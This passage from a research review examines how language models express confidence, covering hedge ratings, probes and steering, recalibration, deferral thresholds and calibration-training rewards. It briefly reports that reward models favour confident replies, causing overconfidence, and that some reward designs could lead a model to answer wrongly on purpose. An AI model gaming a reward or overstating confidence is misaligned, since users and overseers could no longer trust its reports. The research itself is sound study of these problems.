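People's ratings of the same sentence differ by 10 to 20 points, enough for the ranges of neighbouring sentences to overlap. One person gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been" a 65, while another gave "The general consensus is" a 60. The sentence about South Carolina has no hedge, yet its mean rating is only 78, so plain statements don't necessarily sound completely certain.

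People probably disagree more than these examples suggest. The instructions showed raters sample scores, such as 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "It might have been", which would have made their ratings more similar. Tao and colleagues also discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of about 50,000. Three of the six sets of ratings in the examples are suspiciously tidy, each consisting of five consecutive multiples of 5. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70%, a much wider range than any in the table.

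Asking people to rate every new sentence is slow, so researchers usually automate the scoring. They use either a judging model, which is a large language model that reads a sentence and returns a score, or a trained mapper, which is a small model that learns from human ratings. Tao and colleagues compared the two on 1,622 sentences that had at least three surviving ratings. The typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points for their mapper, about 14 for GPT-5 when simply asked for a score, and about 17 for GPT-5 with the more elaborate instructions from Yona and colleagues. The mapper took about a second to score a whole set of answers, while GPT-5 took around ten minutes.

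The comparison favours the mapper, because it trained on other ratings from the same survey and could learn that survey's scale. The instructions from Yona and colleagues use a different scale, on which a sample sentence that begins "I think" scores 0.8 and one that combines "I'm not really sure", "I think" and "may be" scores 0.6. A judge that followed these examples perfectly would disagree with raters who had learned that "I believe" means 60. Some of the measured error therefore comes from different conventions, and decisiveness scores from different papers aren't necessarily comparable.

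### How well hedges match accuracy

Tao and colleagues used their mapper to measure the calibration of hedges in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Llama 4 models, on questions about obscure facts from SimpleQA. When the prompt asked only for a one-sentence answer, the models' wording poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC below 0.55 for seven of the ten models.

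When the prompt also asked the models to hedge if they were uncertain, both ECE and AUROC improved for all ten. Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, with ECE falling from 0.542 to 0.196 and AUROC rising from 0.616 to 0.818. GPT-5 hardly changed (AUROC went from 0.504 to 0.528). Many models therefore have some information about their likely errors that their ordinary replies omit.

With this prompt, words did about as well as stated numbers. Hedges had the lower ECE in seven of the ten models, and each method had the higher AUROC in five. Two features of the scoring complicate the comparison. If the mapper scores answers as the human raters do, it gives an unhedged answer a score well below 100. Because most answers on this test are wrong, that lowers measured overconfidence even though the model has expressed no doubt. AUROC counts a refusal as an answer with a confidence of 0, while ECE leaves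 refusals out. Some of the improvement in AUROC may therefore come from models declining to answer more often rather than from better hedges.

### Whether a model uses each hedge consistently

All these conversions assume that a model uses "perhaps" the way people do. A model might instead use it for answers in which it has fairly high confidence. If it did so consistently, readers could learn this usage, or a program could translate it.

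Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they worked as follows:

1. They asked the model to answer briefly, using at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.
2. A second model picked out the hedge in each sentence, or recorded that there was none.
3. They sampled more answers to the same question. The share that didn't contradict the sentence was the model's internal confidence in it.
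4. They averaged the internal confidence of all the sentences with the same hedge. If the sentences with "I think" averaged 0.8, then 0.8 was the internal meaning of "I think" for that model on that dataset.

These meanings held up fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, where the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. They were less reliable on other datasets, where the average error was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For eight of the models, the internal confidence behind a given hedge had a correlation of at least 0.6 with accuracy on the dataset, so "I think" tends to go with more confidence on easy datasets than on hard ones.

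A small error doesn't show that a model's hedges are informative, because the model could have nearly the same internal confidence behind all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the smallest errors, but the confidence behind its hedges varied little, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. In the other models, the standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of the mean, so most hedges had similar meanings.

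The order of the hedges was more stable between datasets, but in most models this depended largely on counting unhedged sentences as a category. With that category included, the rank correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In most models, then, the most reliable part of the signal is whether a sentence is hedged at all. Deleting a hedge in a rewrite would remove that part, while changing "probably" to "possibly" might lose little about the model's own confidence, even though readers would notice the difference.

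This study measures a model's internal confidence by how much its sampled answers agree with each other. The results therefore concern faithfulness, meaning whether the model's hedges match its internal confidence, and don't show how often answers with each hedge were right.

### Internal signals in thirty models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, covered more models, 30 from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Despite the title, the main results are about stated numbers, because the models gave their confidence as a score from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues compared each score with the token probability of the chosen option on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, so the weak relationship that Ghosh and colleagues found in small models also appears in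 this larger set.

The correlation looks much stronger, at 0.483, after averaging over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt. Most of this is because instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, had both higher token probabilities and higher scores than base models. The correlation was almost exactly zero among instruction-tuned models and 0.26 among base models.

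The correlation was weak partly because instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities near 1 and scores near the top of the scale, and two measures that barely vary can't correlate strongly. Instruction-tuned models also had a higher ECE (0.287 against 0.191), so the models most people use were worse calibrated.

Irrelevant additions at the start of the prompt, whether criticism, approval or unrelated text, raised the stated scores and weakened their correlation with token probability. Telling the model to reflect its internal probabilities didn't significantly strengthen the correlation.

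In a small experiment comparing words with numbers, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 replies to each question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote, giving more weight to more confident replies. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% when the model chose between "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain", and 78.3% when it gave a score from 0 to 10. The scores may have done better because they allow finer distinctions, but the weights also differed. An "uncertain" reply had a third of the weight of a "very confident" one, whereas a score of 1 had a tenth of the weight of a 10. Using weights of 10, 5 and 1 for the three phrases might have narrowed the gap.

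### Hedges in the reasoning of reasoning models

Reasoning models hedge often because phrases like "wait, maybe" and "let me check" are part of how they work through a problem. Gani and colleagues examined whether this hedging reflects internal uncertainty. They tested seven models on five sets of questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive the steps in each model's reasoning were.

Their cleanest comparison is between two instruction-tuned models and versions of them trained further on long reasoning texts. The table shows averages before and after that training. The "hidden-state measure" combines token probabilities with the model's internal states. The "token measure" is high when the model strongly favours a few continuations.

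| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Hidden-state measure | Token measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level questions | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition maths | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graduate-level questions | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 |

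After reasoning training, both models sounded much less sure, but Llama's internal confidence stayed the same or rose. Qwen's token measure of confidence fell by about 0.09, so its extra caution had some internal basis, but its decisiveness fell by more, between 0.22 and 0.38. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful to their internal confidence. This fits Yoon and colleagues' earlier finding that removing hedges from a model's reasoning improved its AUROC. Some of these phrases may not express doubt about the answer, because "let me check" can simply introduce the next step.

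The faithfulness scores are less reliable. Gani and colleagues put the token measure on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by 8 and capping the result at 1. A different divisor would change the gap between confidence and decisiveness, and therefore the score. The direction of the changes in the table is more reliable evidence than the size of any gap.

The same text can look fairly faithful to the model's uncertainty or almost unrelated to it, depending on the internal measure of that uncertainty. Across pieces of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token measure but only 0.10 with sample agreement. Prompts that made ordinary models' hedging more faithful in earlier work had roughly no effect on reasoning models under any of the three measures.

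### Choosing a phrase for a known probability

A model might hedge badly because it doesn't know how sure it is, or because it picks the wrong words for the confidence it has. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the choice of words by giving nine models the probabilities and asking them to describe another system's predictions. The results therefore don't measure the models' confidence in their own answers.

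Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a sighting of the northern lights. The model chose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty of the prediction, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers controlled how high the 100 estimates were and how widely they varied.

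The paper's "calibration" score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher values, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused, which is not the usual meaning of calibration. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and always gave the same reply to the same prompt. Its phrases were also close to their published expert meanings, with an average error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other models, many of them small, had errors between 0.24 and 0.41 and tended to overstate likelihood.

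No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 got 0.37. The models mostly kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". This looks worse than it is, for two reasons:

- **The penalty is heavy.** Under its logarithmic version, a model that used three of the seven phrases in perfect order would score only 0.56.
- **The predictions didn't vary much in uncertainty.** For an event with a probability near one half, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from about 7 percentage points down to under 2. Calling all of these "somewhat certain" isn't absurd.

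When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same replies against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57. But giving the models the exact summary figures didn't help any of them, so the difficulty isn't just in estimating the spread from 100 numbers.

The best model could turn a probability into a suitable phrase almost without error, at least for likelihood. This makes it less plausible that such models hedge poorly because they can't match words like "likely" to probabilities. A system could also get a numerical confidence from a model, then choose the phrase from a fixed list.

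### How readers respond to hedges

Readers respond to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the figures it lists are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the much larger gap between "not sure" and "certain" is unlikely to be. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines how hedges affect reliance and trust. Tao and colleagues cite it as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

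It is harder to establish whether readers can tell which answers to trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers and explanations and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The multiple-choice answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and the short trivia answers from GPT-4o mini. These models are now old, but the experiment mainly tests readers.

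With ordinary explanations, readers separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that was missing from the explanations. The gap may be a little smaller if the figures were calculated exactly by the printed formula, which gives no credit for ties. This would lower the readers' figures more, because two answers are more likely to get the same rating from a reader than the same token probability.

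Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also overconfident in the models, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of token probabilities, so they included more low-confidence questions than a random sample would have. The two models got only 55% and 50% of the selected questions right, so a reader with a realistic idea of how well such models usually do would have overestimated them on these questions.

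In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each step, and also with length. Long explanations, with a median of between 64 and 115 words, produced more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help readers spot mistakes (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). Shortening an explanation can therefore lower a reader's confidence even if every hedge is kept.

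Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the hedges matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's token probability, such as "not sure" when that probability was low. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the hedges in the full experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence, and readers might have relied on them more if they had learned that the hedges tracked it.

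Readers' better judgement in the subset with matching hedges didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most readers lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants in the trivia part of the study were told not to look anything up, but outside an experiment, the main use of a warning like "I'm not sure" is to prompt people to look things up.

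## Why stated confidence runs high and how it can be corrected

A model's stated confidence could run high because nothing in the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, or because the model has that information but doesn't use it when it writes the number. Experiments with small open models mostly support the second explanation, and studies of training suggest why the numbers end up near the top of the scale.

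### What probes find inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the model's activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for signs of accuracy and of stated confidence. They worked as follows:

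1. They had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right.
2. They saved the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.
3. They fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often the model would be right.
4. They fitted a second probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked for a confidence but no answer.

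In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. On new questions, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in success, and the best confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

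Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when it states a confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* supports the claim that the model has the information. It found that a probe in Gemma 3 4B separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence.

The near-right angle is not very surprising, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If a model's stated confidence has little to do with its accuracy, probes for the two should be unrelated. To check for overlap that a single pair of directions would miss, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. All of this evidence is correlational. A probe shows that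 someone with answers marked right or wrong can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

They tested causation with a steering experiment. They asked models to state their confidence under 11 different instructions, most of them urging some degree of caution, and subtracted the average activations when stated confidence was low from the average when it was high. Then they added multiples of this difference to the activations while the model was stating its confidence. Mistral-7B's mean confidence on competition mathematics was 65% without steering, 23% with the strongest downward steering and 99% with the strongest upward steering. The effect was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, where mean confidence ranged only from 53% to 64%. The experiment shows that these activations control the stated number, but it doesn't show why training left that number so loosely connected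 to accuracy.

Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When they prompted the model for a solution as well as a confidence, the directions for accuracy and confidence became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when they prompted for confidence alone. They suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. The reversal may be real, but written reasoning can't have caused it, because the prompt they print puts the confidence first and they took the activations before the model had written any of its solution.

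The researchers corrected the stated confidence by using the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then steering the model towards stating that estimate. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are reductions by factors of between 3 and 11, whereas the paper claims 4 to 7. The method averages 50 stated confidences per question, and the result is a forecast for the question rather than a confidence in a particular answer. Anyone able to run the probe could report its estimate directly, and the paper doesn't test whether steering improves on that.

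### Preference training

Developers usually train chat models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of reply they prefer. The chat model then learns to write replies that get high scores. If the reward model gives confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right, the chat model will learn to be overconfident.

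Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took replies that people had preferred or rejected and made two copies of each, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 at the end of one and a score from 0 to 3 at the end of the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, even when people had rejected the reply. Because the copies differed only in that score, this is causal evidence that stated confidence raises reward models' ratings. It doesn't show that people also prefer higher stated confidence, because the data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores.

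The effect on chat models is harder to establish. On commonsense questions, preference-trained models gave mostly high scores, while their earlier versions used more of the scale. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary preference training also worsens calibration, but their results for Llama3-8B don't support this. They compared ECE before and after training on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine.

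A variant of the training gives clearer evidence. Some of its prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could act on the score directly. Llama3-8B's ECE was higher than after ordinary preference training in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On professional-knowledge questions answered without reasoning, it was 0.495, compared with 0.408. Leng and colleagues then kept the same prompts but used a reward model they had retrained to favour high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. ECE on the professional questions fell to 0.385. Only the reward model had changed, so its bias does cause some overconfidence. But AUROC on these questions was 0.493, no better than chance, so the lower confidence didn't help identify mistakes.

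Their other remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. It scores the reply without the stated confidence, then rewards higher confidence if the score is above the recent average and lower confidence if it is below. This also reduced ECE. However, the adjustment is proportional to the stated confidence, so a model that maximised the reward would always state either the lowest or the highest confidence.

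### Confidence in text labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open chat models with their base versions, which have learned only to continue text. They asked each model to state its confidence in each of the four options separately, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. The ECE of the stated percentages ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models and from 0.41 to 0.71 for the chat models, and every chat model had a higher ECE than its base version. The comparison covers all the training that turns a base model into a chat model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The base models were also poorly calibrated, so later training isn't the only cause.

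They then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. They placed the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and the difference was 27 points when the models chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen model with percentages. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

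This is a controlled experiment, so the presentation caused the difference, but the wording changed along with the apparent author. The prompt asked about "your answer" when it attributed the answer to the model, and about "the answer" when it attributed it to the user. The researchers also supplied all four options, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it. The effect therefore comes from labelling text as the model's own and doesn't require the model to have written it.

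Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This was almost bound to help on their main test, where three out of four options were wrong, so lowering confidence equally for every option would also improve calibration. The improvement was smaller on other tests, with ECE for stated percentages falling by an average of 0.080 on school mathematics and 0.063 on TruthfulQA. This method could make a well-calibrated model underconfident, so it needs testing on each model before use.

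### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the confidences it has stated. Two common functions for this use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the function $\sigma$ that reverses it:

$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive number $T$. Platt scaling multiplies it by a number $a$ and adds another, $b$:

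$$\hat c_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \hat c_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. Platt scaling can also shift the whole set up or down through $b$. (A stated confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so in practice it has to be replaced with a number slightly below 1.)

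Shen proves two limits on these methods. The first is that recalibrating with any strictly increasing function $g$ preserves the order of the answers' confidences, because $c_i > c_j$ exactly when $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$. Any cut-off on the new scale therefore keeps the same answers, and the same mistakes, as some cut-off on the old one. AUROC doesn't change either. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when $a$ is positive, as it was for all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and question set. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases, so it can give several stated confidences the same value. In Shen's data it reduced about 20 distinct levels to about five on average, which leaves fewer possible cut-offs.

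The second limit concerns temperature scaling when every stated confidence is above one half but accuracy is below it. A confidence above one half has a positive logit, which remains positive after division by any $T$, so the result is still above one half. Because ECE can't be smaller than overall overconfidence,

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \text{mean}(\hat c) - \text{accuracy} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}$$

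Qwen2.5-0.5B is in this position on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 22.4% and its ECE was 0.631, so its mean stated confidence was about 0.85. For an answer at 0.85, the logit is $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$, and the two methods give:

| Method | Calculation | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, $T = 2$ | $\sigma(0.87)$ | 0.70 |
| Temperature, $T = 10$ | $\sigma(0.173)$ | 0.54 |
| Temperature, $T = 100$ | $\sigma(0.0173)$ | 0.504 |
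| Platt, $a = 1$ and $b = -2.98$ | $\sigma(-1.25)$ | 0.22 |

No temperature brings the result down to 0.22, and ECE can't fall below $0.5 - 0.224 = 0.276$. The best temperature Shen found gave an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data instead of the illustrative values in the table, gave 0.060.

This limit constrained temperature scaling in eight of the 22 combinations. Shen reports that all eight ended up within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum, but going by the published accuracies, only five did, and the other three were between 1.5 and 3 points above it. Platt scaling reduced ECE in every case except the best-calibrated one, Qwen2.5-14B on school science.

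Platt scaling leaves the small Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA at 0.477, so readers can tell from the rescaled confidence scores that most of its answers are wrong, but not which ones are right.

The fitted function may not suit other questions, even for the same model. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on school science and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which would change a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.91 on the first set and 0.56 on the second. Across the 14 combinations where temperature scaling could work, average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature and 0.155 with one per question set, but 0.072 with a separate temperature for each model on each set. A summary that includes a recalibrated number should label it as recalibrated, because readers might otherwise correct it again or compare it with raw numbers.

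### Certified thresholds for deferring to a human

A system can accept answers with confidence at or above a threshold and send the rest to a person. The threshold should keep the error rate among accepted answers below some limit, such as 20%, but an error rate measured on a small sample could be low by luck.

Shen addresses this with a certificate. The procedure takes 200 questions with known answers and counts the mistakes above each possible threshold. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for proportions, to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the bound becomes stricter as the number of thresholds grows. The procedure picks the lowest threshold whose upper limit is acceptable, or defers every question if there isn't one. The limit for the chosen threshold holds with 95% confidence, provided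 later questions come from the same source as the 200.

Besides the two thresholds for Qwen2.5-14B, the 20% limit produced only one other threshold, for Qwen2.5-7B on school science. That threshold kept 93.3% of answers, and 10.8% of those were wrong. The 10% limit produced no threshold for any of the 22 combinations.

The sample size explains much of this. With 20 possible thresholds, a threshold that keeps all 200 answers can be certified as meeting the 10% limit only if at most eight answers (4%) are wrong. Even the best result in the study, Qwen2.5-14B's error rate of 8.2% on school science, would mean about 16 mistakes in 200. The model was probably below the 10% limit, but 200 questions weren't enough to guarantee it. A larger sample could certify a model like this one, but it wouldn't help a model whose confidence can't separate its mistakes from its right answers.

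The thresholds transferred poorly to a different question set. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating separately for each question set reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but only by discarding about two-thirds of its answers. For Llama3.1-8B, the excess remained about 30 points.

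### A reward that makes honest confidence the best policy

Unlike recalibration, training can improve the ranking of answers as well as the level of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains a model to reason, give an answer and state a confidence $c$, and then rewards the whole reply. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

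$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $q$ of being right. The expected squared error is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, as in the derivation for the Brier score, so the expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned} E[R] &= q - (c-q)^2 - q(1-q) \\ &= q^2 - (c-q)^2 \end{aligned}$$

The second term is zero when $c = q$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so a model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then $q^2$, which is larger for answers more likely to be right. If it states its confidence honestly, a model choosing between an answer with a 0.8 probability of being right and one with a 0.6 probability can expect 0.64 for the first and 0.36 for the second.

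Combining correctness with a proper scoring rule doesn't always work this well. The table shows the best expected reward for three answers, including one that is certain to be wrong:

| Reward | $q = 0$ | $q = 0.6$ | $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared error only | 0 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

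With squared error alone, the best policy is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0. For a stated confidence $c$, the logarithmic penalty is $-\ln c$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. This is also a proper scoring rule, but the penalty is so large that a certainly wrong answer gets a better expected reward than one with a 60% chance of being right.

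*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to give the model good reason to be uncertain. Training with a reward for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, the same ECE the model would get by claiming complete certainty every time. The combined reward gave almost the same accuracy (62.1%) but lowered ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

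Most of the improvement came from the combined reward. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but this approach requires running a second large model.

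*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains only a model's stated confidence. The model is given a question and its own earlier answer, and is rewarded for stating a confidence that fits whether the answer was correct. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the reward is a logarithmic score with limits on extreme values, and such methods can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. That risk seems smaller here because the answer is fixed before the model states its confidence.

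*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the model without reinforcement learning. It scores the probabilities the model assigns to different confidence levels, using a version of the Brier score that the paper proves to be proper. The theory behind all three methods identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *ConfTuner* notes that results also depend on the data, the model's design and the optimisation process.

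### Models that rarely state low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even most wrong answers had high confidence.

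They show mathematically why this slows learning. If a model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $u_i$ is the expected reward for doing so, training changes the model's preference for $c_i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average expected reward. Suppose a model should state 0.3 but does so only once in a thousand replies. However good the reward for 0.3 would be, the factor of 0.001 makes the push towards it tiny. Training can still improve average calibration by moving replies from, say, 0.95 to 0.85. After training with the combined reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was about 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

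Wang and colleagues address this with an extra stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, which average out to the success rate of 0.4. They then select equal numbers of replies for each target, so that training includes many low targets. The model learns what confidence to state from all the selected replies, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

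Training a model to state its confidence can make results worse when few of the targets are low. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a small preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B, had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers to a question determined its target confidence, from 5% to 95%. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the study kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right. Most of these had a target of 95%, so the model could fit the training data by always stating high confidence. With training, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the preregistered criteria for stopping.

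A further experiment, which wasn't in the study's plan, used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. When the targets were shuffled at random among the questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so the gain came from matching targets to questions. But nearly every stated confidence was now either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, giving an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, probably because this version trained the model to repeat its own wrong answers. The result needs replication because it was unplanned and came from a single training run on one small model.

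### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

The table compares models trained with confidence rewards against the same models trained for correctness alone. The first two rows are from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and the others are from Wang and colleagues, who also tested the method from *Rewarding Doubt*. In each row, most of the new tasks differ in kind from the training questions, such as trivia for a model trained on mathematics.

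| Training | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Combined reward, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.24 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
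| CalibSFT, then combined reward, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.52 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.71 |

Every method also helped on new tasks, but ECE there was still high, at 0.18 to 0.31. On such tasks, the model from *Beyond Binary Rewards* often gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The rise in AUROC on new tasks is perhaps the more valuable result, since a strictly increasing recalibration function can't raise AUROC.

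Reinforcement learning appears to be necessary for that rise. Without it, CalibSFT reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE on new tasks from 0.47 before CalibSFT to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's stated confidence became lower in general and slightly worse at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones.

The evidence for the other two training methods is thinner. *ConfTuner* reports that a model trained with a fixed set of confidence tokens can also express confidence in other ways, but leaves open how far this extends to complex conversations. The retrained Gemma model's AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.535 to 0.616, a much smaller gain than on trivia. Its reported accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe after training on 2,000 trivia questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the standard chat version at 58%. The retrained model wrote its answers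 in a different format, which required a different program to read them, so the format may account for some of the increase.

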